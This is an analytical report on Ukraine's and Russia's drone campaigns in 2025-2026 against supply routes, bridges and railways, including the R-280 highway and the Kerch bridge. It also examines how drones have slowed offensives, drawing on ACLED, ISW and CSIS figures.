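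Trains were still how Ukraine moved soldiers and supplies in late November, according to *First Russia closed Ukraine’s skies. Now it is hunting the railway* (Vivdych, 2026). Their load has also grown. After Russian attacks drove most ships from the Black Sea ports in August, the railways carried about 600,000 tons of farm exports in 26 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia drove most ships from Ukraine’s ports*.

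### The bridges of Odesa Oblast

The southwestern corner of Odesa Oblast depends on two road bridges over the Dniester River, at Zatoka and Mayaky. Supplies from Romania cross them on the way to the rest of Ukraine. In December 2025, Russia attacked both, along with railway bridges in the area.

At Zatoka, Russia reportedly used glide bombs as well as Shaheds. At Mayaky, Shaheds probably scattered small munitions across the bridge, and a ballistic missile later reportedly struck the repair crews. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advises Ukraine's Defense Ministry, judged that these munitions couldn't have destroyed the bridge. But they could make it too dangerous to cross or repair, which interrupts traffic with much less explosive than destroying it would take. Ukraine temporarily closed some border checkpoints with Moldova on December 19 because of the attack and power cuts.

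### Harm to civilians

On December 18, a drone hit a car on the Mayaky bridge, killing a mother and injuring her three children. The January strike on a passenger train in Kharkiv Oblast killed at least five people. On February 1, four Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, close to the E-50, killing at least 12 people and injuring 16. Beskrestnov reported that operators could control these Shaheds live through a mesh network. A navigation error is unlikely because all four hit the same bus. The attacks in early August killed six railway workers.

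By late 2026, Rubikon was also defending occupied territory against Ukraine's mid-range drones. In November, Ukraine hit Rubikon's base in occupied Berdiansk, 106 kilometers behind the front. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia’s Drone Attacks*, counted more than ten strikes in the footage. Ukrainian officials said instructors were among the casualties, but the full damage is unknown. On November 24, Ukraine's General Staff again named Rubikon's Berdiansk site among its targets, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says the Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian logistics*.

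Rubikon crews had also arrived on the border near Kharkiv. Kulish (2026) reported in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* that dozens of FPV drones flew into the city in the days around December 1 and hit buses, passengers, cars and buildings. A Ukrainian air defense officer there blamed the surge on Rubikon and said the attacks had no strategic value. He thought the crews were hunting civilians as a kind of final exam. Kharkiv had started hanging nets inside the city only that fall, almost a year after the first FPV reached it.

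## How did Ukraine use drones against Russian roads, bridges and railways?

Russia supplies its southern front and its garrison in Crimea largely along one highway, the R-280. It runs about 700 kilometers near the coast, from Rostov-on-Don in Russia through Mariupol, Berdiansk and Melitopol to Crimea. Russia has relied on it heavily since October 2022, when a truck bomb damaged the Kerch Strait bridge, which links Crimea directly to Russia. The authorities then barred heavy and hazardous loads such as fuel from the bridge.

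For most of the war, the R-280 was too far behind the front for Ukraine to attack individual trucks on it. Ukraine became able to do so in the spring of 2026, mainly because it had weakened Russian air defenses and had the Hornet drone. Russia then moved its supplies to back roads, railways and ships, and Ukraine attacked those too.

### Six months on the R-280

The most systematic record of the campaign comes from ACLED, a research group that catalogs violent events in wars worldwide. Its *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026) counts 361 Ukrainian attacks between January 1 and June 30 within 20 kilometers of the highway or 10 kilometers of the fixed road crossings into Crimea. Drones carried out nine in ten of these attacks. ACLED sorted the attacks by target, using its written notes on each event.

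| Month (2026) | Attacks in the corridor | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 20 to 25 a month | Strikes on radars, air defenses and depots, mostly in Crimea |
| March | 46 | 11 attacks on trucks, tankers and convoys |
| April | 80 | 30 attacks on trucks, tankers and convoys |
| May | fewer than in April | A lull in the middle of the month, then a sharp rise |
| June | at least 105 | Bridges, railways and energy sites added to the targets |

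The June figure is a calculation. The first four months had at most 176 attacks, which leaves at least 185 for May and June combined, and fewer than 80 of those were in May.

ACLED divides the campaign into three phases. In January and February, Ukraine mainly attacked the air defenses that could have shot down its slow drones. In March and April it turned to vehicles, and in June to bridges and railways. The phases overlapped, and Ukraine never stopped hitting air defenses. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *17 air defense assets and 30 command posts hit* reports that mid-range strikes in August also hit six bridges and more than 20 depots.

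The campaign takes few people. ACLED cites reports that about ten drone units, with 5,000 to 8,000 personnel in total, were attacking the supplies of 250,000 to 300,000 Russian soldiers, or 30 to 60 Russians for each Ukrainian. It has also been fairly cheap. On May 27 the Ukrainian government set aside another 5 billion hryvnias ($113 million) for the units with the best results, enough to buy around 20,000 Hornets.

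### Why other counts are higher

Axe (2026), in *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare*, reports 630 hits on Russian trucks in August and 770 in September, more than in any other month of the year. These counts are much larger than ACLED's highest published monthly figure for attacks on vehicles, which is 30.

Much of this gap comes from what each count includes. If drones burn five trucks in a convoy, that may be one attack but it is five hits. ACLED also leaves out roads more than 20 kilometers from the highway, and its study ends in June, before many of the attacks took place. The 22 percent rise between Axe's two months is probably a better guide to the trend than any comparison with ACLED.

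Counts based on video fall between the two. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* reports that Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. *No fuel, no weapons*, a CNN investigation by Lister, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues, puts the total at about 150, most of them since the beginning of May. Both counts miss strikes without published video, and CNN thinks there were probably many.

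The sources disagree about whether the campaign grew in May. Tochnyi's count more than doubled that month, while ACLED's fell. Both counts can be accurate if the drones followed Russian trucks onto roads outside ACLED's corridor, or if Ukrainian units published more of their footage. Azov, the unit that started the attacks on trucks, had begun publicizing its strikes only in mid-April.

Drones also don't destroy every truck they hit. An analyst at a Kyiv think tank told the Kyiv Independent that drones had hit 125 trucks on the main routes and destroyed or burned more than 80 of them, about two thirds. In one video, a drone dives at mechanics who are changing the melted tires of a truck that an earlier drone had burned. A count of hits could include that truck twice.

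### Closed roads and escorted convoys

In mid-May, Russia temporarily closed the R-280 to military traffic, assigned escorts to convoys and restricted when military vehicles could move. On May 21, the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson Oblast also banned non-essential traffic from the oblast's stretch of the road, citing the drones.

Ukrainian attacks in the corridor fell sharply during those weeks, but this was not necessarily a Russian success, because the highway was empty. Fewer supplies may have reached Russian forces than during the earlier weeks of heavier attacks, depending on how much traffic took other routes.

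The lull ended when attacks rose from 25 a week in late May to 42 a week in early June. On May 28, drones from Ukrainian military intelligence set several fuel tankers on fire and briefly blocked the highway, forcing the traffic behind them to take long detours.

Russia's other protective measures were fairly simple. It posted soldiers with assault rifles along the roads, set up jammers and sent mobile fire teams with the vehicles, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group of Russian investigators who follow the war from abroad. Jammers and rifles are unlikely to stop a Hornet that has already locked on to its target.

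Escorts have not made convoys safe. Axe's September record came after Russian trucks had started traveling with their own air defense. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Logistics Convoy as Escort Teams Scatter* describes footage from a Ukrainian drone battalion that destroyed three military trucks and two fuel tankers in one convoy. This is a single video chosen by the Ukrainian side, so it isn't evidence of how convoys usually fare. But convoys put many targets in one place, so a drone crew that finds one truck is likely to find the others.

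Detours have similar problems. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes long convoys under military guard on secondary roads, and private carriers who struggle to insure their vehicles. Ukraine also struck the bypass roads, including bridges at Volodymyrivka and Novoazovsk in the last week of June.

### Bridges, pontoons and railways

Crimea is nearly an island, and only a few crossings connect it to the occupied mainland. In June Ukraine went after them:

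- Chonhar road bridge: June 8
- Henichesk road and rail bridge: June 10, 17 and 20
- Vladyslavivka rail bridge, inside Crimea: June 18 and 19

Satellite images confirm damage at Chonhar and Henichesk. Ukraine had already hit the Chonhar bridge with Storm Shadow cruise missiles in 2023, but at about $2 million each, it couldn't afford to keep using them. ACLED reports that the drones Ukraine now uses against bridges cost less than $50,000 each, so it can buy at least 40 for the price of one missile. Each drone does much less damage, but Ukraine can attack again every few days, before repairs are finished. ACLED recorded 14 attacks on Henichesk in the first half of the year, eight of them in June.

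Russia built pontoon bridges next to the damaged crossings, but they can't carry trucks with heavy axle loads. RUSI describes traffic jams at the Chonhar crossing, where waiting trucks made easy targets. Ukraine attacked the pontoons at Chonhar and Dzhankoi within days of their construction. Russia also began a new route along the Arabat Spit, a long sandbar on Crimea's eastern side, which Ukraine had not struck as of early July. The remaining road into Crimea, through Armiansk and Perekop in the west, is longer and just as predictable.

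Putting a bridge permanently out of use takes longer than damaging it. Ukraine's General Staff said in November that the Chonhar and Henichesk bridges "went down" in the autumn, at least two months after the first June strikes. By then the campaign had also moved east. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Strikes Six Bridges Along Critical Russian Military Supply Route to Crimea*, Ukraine struck six bridges on the R-280 in the six weeks from early October. John Helin of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird, quoted in The Insider's *Ukraine is targeting the main and backup supply routes to Crimea* (2026), said the damage was pushing Russian traffic onto secondary roads, slowing deliveries and using resources for repairs and temporary crossings.

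After the attacks on the highway, Russia moved more of its supplies by rail, and Ukraine increased its attacks on the railways in June. To protect repair crews and supply trains, Russia brought back the Soviet-era idea of armored trains, but drones have stranded some of these by destroying their locomotives. Russia had also pulled a reserve unit, BARS-32, from the front line in 2025 to guard the railways of occupied Zaporizhzhia Oblast. The unit says it has shot down drones aimed at trains. Similar teams on the R-280 had achieved little when RUSI assessed them.

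### Ships in the Sea of Azov

Supplies can also reach Crimea by sea from Rostov and other Russian ports. Three ferries that used to cross the Kerch Strait were already out of service after Ukrainian attacks that began in 2024.

In July 2026 Ukraine turned to the remaining ships in the Sea of Azov. By ACLED's count, it attacked 200 or more vessels there and in the Black Sea between July 1 and 25, or about eight a day. The vessels included ferries and support ships that supplied Crimea, but also shadow-fleet tankers, which Russia uses to sell oil despite sanctions. The total therefore overstates how many vessels supplying Crimea were attacked, and ACLED gives no breakdown.

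The attacks temporarily halted navigation on the Don-Azov Canal, which connects the Don River to the sea, and sharply reduced traffic across the Kerch Strait. ACLED points out that sea traffic is harder to stop than traffic over a bridge, because no single strike closes the route. Ukraine has to keep attacking ships for as long as it wants them to stay in port.

### The fall of the Kerch road bridge

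The Kerch crossing is a road bridge and a railway bridge side by side, each with a large steel arch over the shipping channel. Ukraine had attacked it several times before 2026. A truck bomb brought down two road spans in 2022, naval drones collapsed another section in July 2023, and in 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had attacked the underwater foundations. Russia restored traffic after each attack.

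In the summer of 2026, RUSI thought Ukraine could probably disable the bridge but might hold back because its allies might disapprove and Russia might escalate. Ukraine attacked anyway in November. The SBU said the operation took about a month, had seven stages and consisted mostly of destroying radars, air defenses and jammers on the way to the bridge.

The first hit on the Kerch Bridge's road arch came early on November 16. *Russia's Prized Kerch Bridge Struck In Ukrainian Drone Onslaught* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video of a propeller-driven drone approaching the bridge. Russian television briefly showed the arch bent, and satellite images also showed damage there. The following night, the arch and a span of the roadway fell into the strait.

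President Zelensky named eleven types of drone and missile that took part in the whole operation. For the final night, he and the SBU gave these accounts, which Altman (2026), in *What We Know About Ukraine’s Strikes That Cut Russia’s Kerch Bridge*, and other reporters quoted:

| Weapon | Type | Reported part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Palianytsia | Jet-powered "missile-drone" | Struck the road bridge; the SBU credits it with the collapse |
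| Neptune | Cruise missile | Struck the railway bridge |
| Ruta | Drone | Struck the railway bridge |
| Flamingo | Cruise missile with a warhead of over 1,100 kg | Precision strike, steered until the last seconds |

It isn't settled which weapon brought the arch down. The SBU credits the Palianytsia, according to *Missile-drones, cruise missiles, and a Flamingo guided to the last second* (Zoria, 2026). The Associated Press report *Ukrainian drones and missiles strike Kerch Bridge that links Russia with Crimea* (Arhirova and Hatton, 2026) attributes the final blow to Flamingo missiles, based on Zelensky's statement. But Zelensky also listed the Flamingo, under its official designation FP-5, among the weapons that struck the railway side. The drone that bent the arch the day before probably helped too.

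The collapse is well documented. The AP could not verify Ukraine's images, but Vigil Consilium's *The Kerch Bridge lost its road arch* (2026) notes that Reuters verified the footage, and Russian officials have since discussed repairs. Russia's Defense Ministry said it shot down 1,336 drones on the first night and 1,441 on the second, each a record at the time. Most were far from Kerch, but attacks on that scale must have left Russia with little air defense to spare.

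Large missiles and jet-powered weapons were therefore an important part of the attack, which fits the general rule that big structures need heavy warheads. The propeller drone is a partial exception, because one well-placed hit was apparently enough to deform the steel arch, which is easier to damage than a thick concrete pier.

### What Russia lost at Kerch

The half of the bridge that fell had been closed to heavy loads since 2022, so its loss affected mostly cars and other light traffic. Ukraine's General Staff called the bridge "the main artery" for fuel, ammunition and equipment, which was an exaggeration for that half.

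The railway bridge matters more, and it has been open most of the time since. Trains were running again on the afternoon of November 17, despite a damaged arch. Another drone attack stopped them on November 19, but one of the two tracks reopened that day, and Russia announced a full restoration by November 21, according to Xinhua's *Train services fully restored on Crimean Bridge* (2026). Trains may have to be lighter or slower than before to cross the damaged bridge, but Russia has published no figures on their weight or speed.

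On December 5 the regional railway began carrying passenger cars across by train, while their owners travel separately. Meduza's *Russia refuses to give timeline for restoring Crimean Bridge* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy prime minister would not give a repair date because of unspecified "risks". Independent experts doubt that Russia can repair the arch during the war. Zelensky has reportedly ordered more strikes to destroy the whole bridge.

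*Russia lost the Kerch Bridge's road span* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War expects supplies to Crimea to suffer. That forecast depends on the R-280 highway, which traffic that used the road bridge must now take unless it goes by rail. *Implications of the Strikes on the Kerch Bridge* (Tannehill, 2026) argues that the bridge is less important than people have claimed.

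RUSI had foreseen political risks, but Britain's defense secretary praised the attack the same day. Russia hit two of Kyiv's main bridges with seven ballistic missiles that night, but it had been striking Ukrainian bridges long before the attack.

### A thousand trucks

A simple model helps explain how losing a few dozen trucks a day could matter to an army of 300,000. Suppose Russia has 1,000 trucks that each carry 10 tonnes and make one trip a day, for a total of 10,000 tonnes a day. With Vershinin's loading times and road speed, a truck can make one trip a day to a depot up to 360 kilometers away, or about half the length of the R-280.

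If Russia has 1,000 trucks making one trip a day and drones destroy 1 percent of them on each trip, it loses ten trucks on the first day, and deliveries hardly change at first. Without replacements, the fleet shrinks to 740 trucks after 30 days and to half its original size after 69.

If Russia puts the trucks in convoys, they have to wait for each other and for their escorts, then drive at the speed of the slowest truck or take a back road. Doubling the trip time this way would immediately cut deliveries to 5,000 tonnes a day, even if drones hit no more trucks.

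| Case | Start | After 30 days | After 90 days | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convoys, 1% loss per trip, trucks replaced | 10,000 t/day | 10,000 t/day | 10,000 t/day | 900,000 t |
| No convoys, 1% loss per trip, no replacements | 10,000 t/day | 7,400 t/day | 4,050 t/day | 595,000 t |
| Convoys, no losses | 5,000 t/day | 5,000 t/day | 5,000 t/day | 450,000 t |
| Convoys, 0.5% loss per trip, no replacements | 5,000 t/day | 4,640 t/day | 3,990 t/day | 404,000 t |

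These totals ignore the cargo that burns with the trucks, which is at most 1 percent of each day's load.

In this model, convoys deliver less in total than unprotected trucks for the first 160 days, even if the convoys lose nothing, because the precautions reduce deliveries more than the drones do. Over 90 days, convoys deliver more only if about 1.8 percent or more of unprotected trucks would be lost per trip and Russia can't replace them. A commander may still choose convoys, since drivers are harder to replace than trucks and may refuse to go alone.

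If each of Axe's 770 hits in September had destroyed a full 10-tonne truck, Russia would have lost 7,700 tonnes of cargo that month, less than the model fleet carries in a day. Losing the trucks would hurt Russia more than losing the cargo. At the two-thirds destruction rate from the Kyiv think tank, Russia would have to replace roughly 500 trucks a month. It is unclear what share of its truck fleet in the south that is, because the fleet's real size is unknown.

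Even a 50 percent drop in deliveries causes no shortage at the front if the army needs only 4,000 tonnes a day, but an army that needs 8,000 has to draw on its stocks until they run out.

### Italy, Korea and Vietnam

Air forces have tried to cut off armies' supplies before, usually with disappointing results. In March 1944, the Allies began Operation Strangle, attacking railways, bridges, roads and coastal shipping in Italy from the air to force the German armies south of Rome to withdraw. The Germans repaired what they could, drove trucks at night and used small coastal vessels. They needed only a small part of the Italian railways' normal capacity, and they held their line until the Allies attacked on the ground in May.

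The bombing did help once that offensive began. Frederick Sallagar, who studied the operation for the RAND Corporation in 1972, concluded that it had failed to deny the Germans supplies but had badly limited their movement. They lacked the transport and open roads to shift reserves quickly.

The United States reused the name Strangle for a campaign in Korea in 1951. The Chinese and North Koreans kept their troops supplied there too, partly because the front had become static and the troops needed less.

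American aircraft used sensors to hunt individual trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. The U.S. Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the CIA thought North Vietnam had. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam still had enough supplies in place to launch a large offensive with tanks.

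The Russians have responded much as the Germans did, with repairs, back roads and boats. Darkness doesn't hide them from thermal cameras, and Ukraine can watch a road for months more cheaply than any bomber fleet could. Most claimed hits come with video, so an error as large as the one in Laos is unlikely. But like the earlier defenders, Russia's army can get by on much less than its roads and railways once carried, as long as it doesn't have to move far or fight hard everywhere at once.

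### How much less reached the front?

Nobody has published figures on how much cargo reaches Russian troops in the south. There is good evidence of the strikes, the damaged bridges and the road restrictions, which the occupation authorities ordered openly. Reports of long delays are also credible, since both RUSI and Helin describe them and queues at a pontoon bridge are hard to hide.

In May, filling stations in Sevastopol ran out of gasoline, as the city's Russian-appointed governor acknowledged, and drivers lined up for fuel in Melitopol and Mariupol. Ukraine was also bombing refineries at the time, so attacks on trucks can't explain all of these civilian shortages. Military stocks could also have stayed full if the occupation government gave the army priority.

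There is little evidence from the front. Dmytro Putiata, a former Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that some Russian units had cut diesel use by up to 20 percent and that some depots and command posts had moved back into Russia. He attributed this to mid-range strikes before the main campaign against trucks. The Insider wrote only that the attacks "may be reducing" the tempo of Russian operations. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian logistics could undermine impact of new mobilization* cites a firmer judgment from the Institute for the Study of War, that drones were hindering Russian troop movements toward the front. That judgment covers attacks near the front as well as on distant highways, so it is weak evidence about the R-280 alone.

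Rob Lee of FPRI expected the campaign to have "some effect" on Russian offensives but said in late May that its overall impact was still unclear. Six months later, there have been far more hits, but there is still no figure for the tonnage of supplies that arrived.

Any effect could also fade. ACLED expected the campaign to continue unless Russia rebuilt its air defenses in the south within three to six months, but thought Russia could at least strengthen those around key crossings sooner. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) reported that strikes were still happening daily in September, but described Ukraine's advantage as "not set in stone". The regiment Farrell visited launches drones the size of a small car, which operators can steer by satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine. Azov had also used satellite internet, adding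 a Starlink terminal to the Hornet to extend its range.

This makes Ukraine dependent on SpaceX, which cut off the Russians in February. Tannehill wrote in November that someone was again slowing satellite connections for anything moving faster than about 160 kilometers per hour, which made mid-range strikes much harder. SpaceX had denied the most recent Ukrainian claims of such limits. The Hornet cruises below that speed, so the limit would mainly affect faster drones. The Flamingo flies much faster, yet Zelensky said its link at Kerch worked until the last seconds. Either the limit didn't apply that night or the missile used another connection.

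## Do drones slow offensives down or speed them up?

Since 2024, most major offensives in Ukraine have moved the front by less than 100 meters a day. In January 2026, CSIS measured four Russian offensives, and in July its *Russian Blood and Treasure* added newer ones, including one by Ukraine.

| Offensive | Period | Distance | Meters per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Chasiv Yar | Feb. 2024 to Jan. 2026 | 10 km | 15 |
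| Russia, Kupyansk | Nov. 2024 to Jan. 2026 | 9.5 km | 23 |
| Russia, Kostyantynivka | Aug. 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 |
| Russia, Pokrovsk | Feb. 2024 to Jan. 2026 | almost 50 km | 70 |
| Russia, Slovyansk | Dec. 2025 to June 2026 | 15 km | 90 |
| Ukraine, Oleksandrivka | Jan. to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 |
| Russia, Hulyaipole | Nov. 2025 to Jan. 2026 | 18.5 km | 297 |

CSIS's *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* puts the British and French advance on the Somme in 1916 at about 80 meters a day, the advance at Gorizia on the Italian front at 500, and the German attack toward Oboyan at Kursk in 1943 at 3,220. Advances were also fast in the opening phases of the war in Ukraine in 2022, at roughly 3,000 to more than 7,000 meters a day. A commonly quoted figure for Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive that September is 7,400.

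The Russian push to Pokrovsk advanced at a similar speed to the Somme offensive, which lasted about four and a half months. But the Russian push continued for almost five times as long and moved the front about four times as far.

### What the measurements count

CSIS calculates an offensive's rate of advance by dividing the straight-line distance the front moved by the number of days. The result depends heavily on which days CSIS counts. Russia took most of Chasiv Yar in the summer of 2025 and gained little afterward, but CSIS includes those later months, which lowers the average. At Hulyaipole, CSIS starts counting in the month when the advance sped up. If it had included the previous three months, and the front had not moved during them, the rate would have been about 120 meters a day instead of 297.

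The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) measures the area where it has evidence that Russian troops took or consolidated positions. It keeps a separate total that adds places they have infiltrated but don't control. By the stricter count, Russia gained 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 it gained 2.9 a day, down 70 percent from 9.76 a day in the same months of 2025.

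The front is more than 1,000 kilometers long, so a gain of 13.2 square kilometers a day, spread evenly, would move it about 13 meters a day, and a gain of 2.9 square kilometers would move it about 3 meters. CSIS's figures are higher because CSIS picks the places where an army was trying hardest to advance.

Later in 2026 Russia's gains shrank to almost nothing. ISW credited it with 90 square kilometers in August, compared with 506 in August 2025. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026), which carries ISW's figures, reports that Russia took 140 square kilometers in October and lost 167, its second net loss in a row. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites ISW figures of nearly 197 square kilometers taken that month and a net gain of just under 20. Russia took about 40 percent more ground in November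 than in October, but its net gain stayed near zero because Ukraine kept taking ground back.

Other counts for November disagree on which side gained ground. ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026) cites an analysis by the news agency AFP that also puts Russia's gain at less than 20 square kilometers, but AFP has used ISW's data before, so its figure may not be independent of ISW's. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometers and that Russia had a net loss of territory. A retired officer from Russian-occupied Luhansk claimed that Russia took about 300 square kilometers, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре* (2026).

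Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of captured territory. One mapmaker may count a village as Russian when two soldiers appear in it, while another may wait for signs of control. AFP's total for 2025 was over 5,600 square kilometers because it included areas that Russia only claimed, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysis shows Russia made most territorial gains in 2025* (2026) explains. CSIS gives 4,831 square kilometers for the same year.

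The slowdown in Russia's advance is more certain than the figure for any single month. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* compares a Ukrainian mapping project, DeepState, with a Russian one, Slivochny Kapriz. DeepState recorded Russian gains of 445 square kilometers in December 2025 and 27 in July 2026. Slivochny Kapriz counts any place where Russian soldiers have appeared as a Russian gain, but its monthly total still fell from at least 550 square kilometers in 2025 to 112 in June 2026.

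### How drones slow an attack

Drones interfere with both steps an army usually takes to break through a defended line. The army first gathers enough troops and vehicles in one place to overwhelm the defenders, then sends fresh units through the gap before the enemy can close it.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine can gather enough force for a breakthrough within 30 kilometers of the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Reconnaissance drones spot vehicles as they assemble or approach, and attack drones, artillery and mines then destroy them. Several Russian mechanized pushes in the second half of 2024 gained some ground but didn't restore operational maneuver, and by early 2025 Russia was attacking mostly with infantry, according to ISW's *Russia has Failed to Break Ukraine* (2025).

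Attackers split up so that the enemy doesn't find all of them when he spots one group. Suppose a group of three soldiers has a 40 percent chance of crossing the kill zone unseen. If ten such groups go separately, four groups, or 12 soldiers, get through on average. If all 30 soldiers go together, and the enemy finds everyone as soon as he spots one group, their chance of arriving unseen is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. A real platoon would do better than that, because its members share the same cover and the same gaps in surveillance. But even if its chance were 1 in 20, an average of only 1.5 soldiers would get through, compared with 12 if they went separately.

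Since 2025, Russia has attacked mainly by infiltrating soldiers in groups of one to three, as at Pokrovsk. They move through tree lines, cellars and pipes, and attack a strongpoint once about a squad has gathered behind the Ukrainian positions. The two sides' positions become so mixed that neither holds a continuous line.

Most of the soldiers who try this probably fail. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Euromaidan Press described groups of two to six who walk 15 to 20 kilometers carrying everything they need, and said only one soldier in 15 survives. At that rate, Russia would have to send 150 soldiers to assemble a squad of ten. The estimate comes from one operator on the opposing side, so the real survival rate may be much higher, especially in bad weather.

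Even a successful squad seldom leads to a breakthrough, because the force that should follow it is too far away. A column 30 kilometers back could drive that distance in an hour, but it would be in view of drones for most of the trip. Reinforcements on foot may need up to three days, as some Ukrainian infantry do. Meanwhile, a Ukrainian drone crew already in range can attack the squad within minutes of finding it.

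Drones therefore slow movement even as they speed up killing. Russia attacks somewhere on the front every day, but its offensives still move slowly because each group that gets through has to wait for others before it can do anything more. The defenders can use that time to find the group or to fill the gap behind it.

Russian casualties per square kilometer captured have also risen. Radio Svoboda, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, divided Ukrainian estimates of Russian casualties by DeepState's figures for captured ground and got 85 in 2025 and 290 in 2026. The 2025 figure holds up fairly well, since CSIS's own casualty estimate and area figure give 86. But the ratio is no longer useful when an advance almost stops. Ukraine's General Staff estimated 68,104 Russian casualties in November 2026, which would be more than 3,400 per square kilometer of Russia's net gain as measured by ISW.

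### Mines, terrain, manpower and weather

Offensives were slow long before drones, as the Somme shows. Ukraine's attack toward Robotyne in the summer of 2023 advanced only about 90 meters a day, by a commonly quoted estimate. Both armies had far fewer drones then, but Russia had laid deep minefields in front of prepared trenches. The advance of 70 meters a day toward Pokrovsk is weak evidence about drones on its own, because an army can be that slow without them. CSIS lists dense minefields, layered fortifications and heavy shelling alongside drones as reasons for the slow pace.

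Terrain also affects how fast an offensive moves. Chasiv Yar stands on high ground with a canal that Russian troops had to cross repeatedly. Their advance there was a twentieth as fast as the one toward Hulyaipole, although both sides had drones in both places.

The change over time is better evidence. Russia advanced 70 percent more slowly in early 2026 than in early 2025, though Ukraine had mines and trenches in both periods. Ukraine was also hitting more targets with drones. Its drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, reported that hits rose steadily from September 2025, to more than 2,000 on each of three days in mid-May 2026.

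Several other things changed over the same months, including Russia's loss of Starlink. Weather probably explains part of the slowdown in late December and early January, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026). But bad weather can also help the attacker, as in a village described in Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Dec 1–5, 2025* (2025), where fog seems to have let Russian soldiers slip in.

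Russia was also running short of soldiers. CSIS estimates that each month in 2026 it suffered 30,000 to 34,000 casualties and recruited about 27,000 people. Some of the wounded return, but the units at the front were probably getting weaker, and the drone operator quoted above thought the new soldiers were much worse trained. The shortage is hard to separate from the effect of drones, because drones caused much of it. Some estimates that CSIS cites attribute more than 90 percent of Russian casualties to drones.

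Ukraine's own shortage of infantry has had the opposite effect, because infiltration depends on the gaps it leaves in the line.

More drones probably do not always mean slower offensives. Russia took 3,604 square kilometers in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, about a third more, even though drones became much more common on both sides in 2025. Most likely, Russia used drones better that year than it had before, and better than Ukraine did in the places where Russia attacked.

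### How drones help an attacker

Drones can weaken a defense before the infantry arrives, and Russia's 2025 campaign against Ukrainian supply lines is the best example. After months of strikes on the roads behind Hulyaipole, Russian troops advanced more than four times as fast there as they had toward Pokrovsk.

The results were still modest. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) describes the capture of Pokrovsk as a kind of slow operational maneuver, because Russia collapsed a section of the front, but only after a 22-month campaign. The infantry still had to walk in, and Russia had no mobile force ready to advance beyond the city once it fell. Even as Russian advances sped up in the fall of 2025, ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) described them as limited to walking pace. By then, Russian troops had been inside Pokrovsk for more than 118 days and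 had consolidated control of 66 percent of it.

Timing the attack is also difficult, because the attacker has to wait for the defenders' stocks to run down but attack before they find another way to bring in supplies. Ukraine's ground robots and heavy drones have made this timing harder.

### Ukraine's mechanized counterattacks in 2026

In early 2026, near Oleksandrivka on the border between Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia oblasts, Ukraine set out to remove the drones that would have stopped its armored vehicles, and then used the vehicles.

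Ukraine began preparing months earlier. From November 2025 to May 2026, ISW collected visual evidence of at least 107 Ukrainian strikes on Russian air defense systems and radars across the theater. With fewer air defenses to face, Ukraine could fly more and larger drones over Russian-held ground. It also targeted Russian drone crews. The counterattack began by January 29, a few days before Russia lost Starlink.

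Then Ukraine concentrated its own drones. According to a Russian military blogger, it sent up 300 to 400 at once in February over a small sector about 20 kilometers deep. The blogger may have exaggerated the number to excuse a defeat. But Ukrainian armored vehicles did get through, and in March some were 19 kilometers behind the positions where observers had previously seen Russian troops.

According to CSIS, the front moved about 12 kilometers between late January and early June, so the deepest vehicles went well beyond the ground that Ukraine secured. The average pace was 90 meters a day, the same as at Robotyne.

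Ukraine probably advanced faster than that average at first. By mid-March, it had retaken around 400 square kilometers near Oleksandrivka and Hulyaipole. If it had gained nearly all of the 12 kilometers by then, it advanced about 270 meters a day in those weeks, close to Russia's 297 toward Hulyaipole. In that case, the fastest offensive on each side in CSIS's table reached roughly the same speed, held it for at most about two months, and then slowed down. That speed is much faster than the Somme but only about a tenth of the slowest pace CSIS gives for the opening phases of 2022. Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk Oblast in August 2024, which the table leaves out, was also far faster than either offensive.

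The attack disrupted Russia's plans more than the distance it advanced would suggest. ISW assesses that Russia moved airborne troops and naval infantry south from the Pokrovsk and Dobropillya areas, probably in part to stop the attack. Those units were then unavailable for the main Russian offensive in Donetsk Oblast.

In May, Ukraine used armored vehicles again near Borova, farther north, and got them two to five kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. ISW thought these attacks might begin a new, more mobile phase of the war, but said it was too early to tell.

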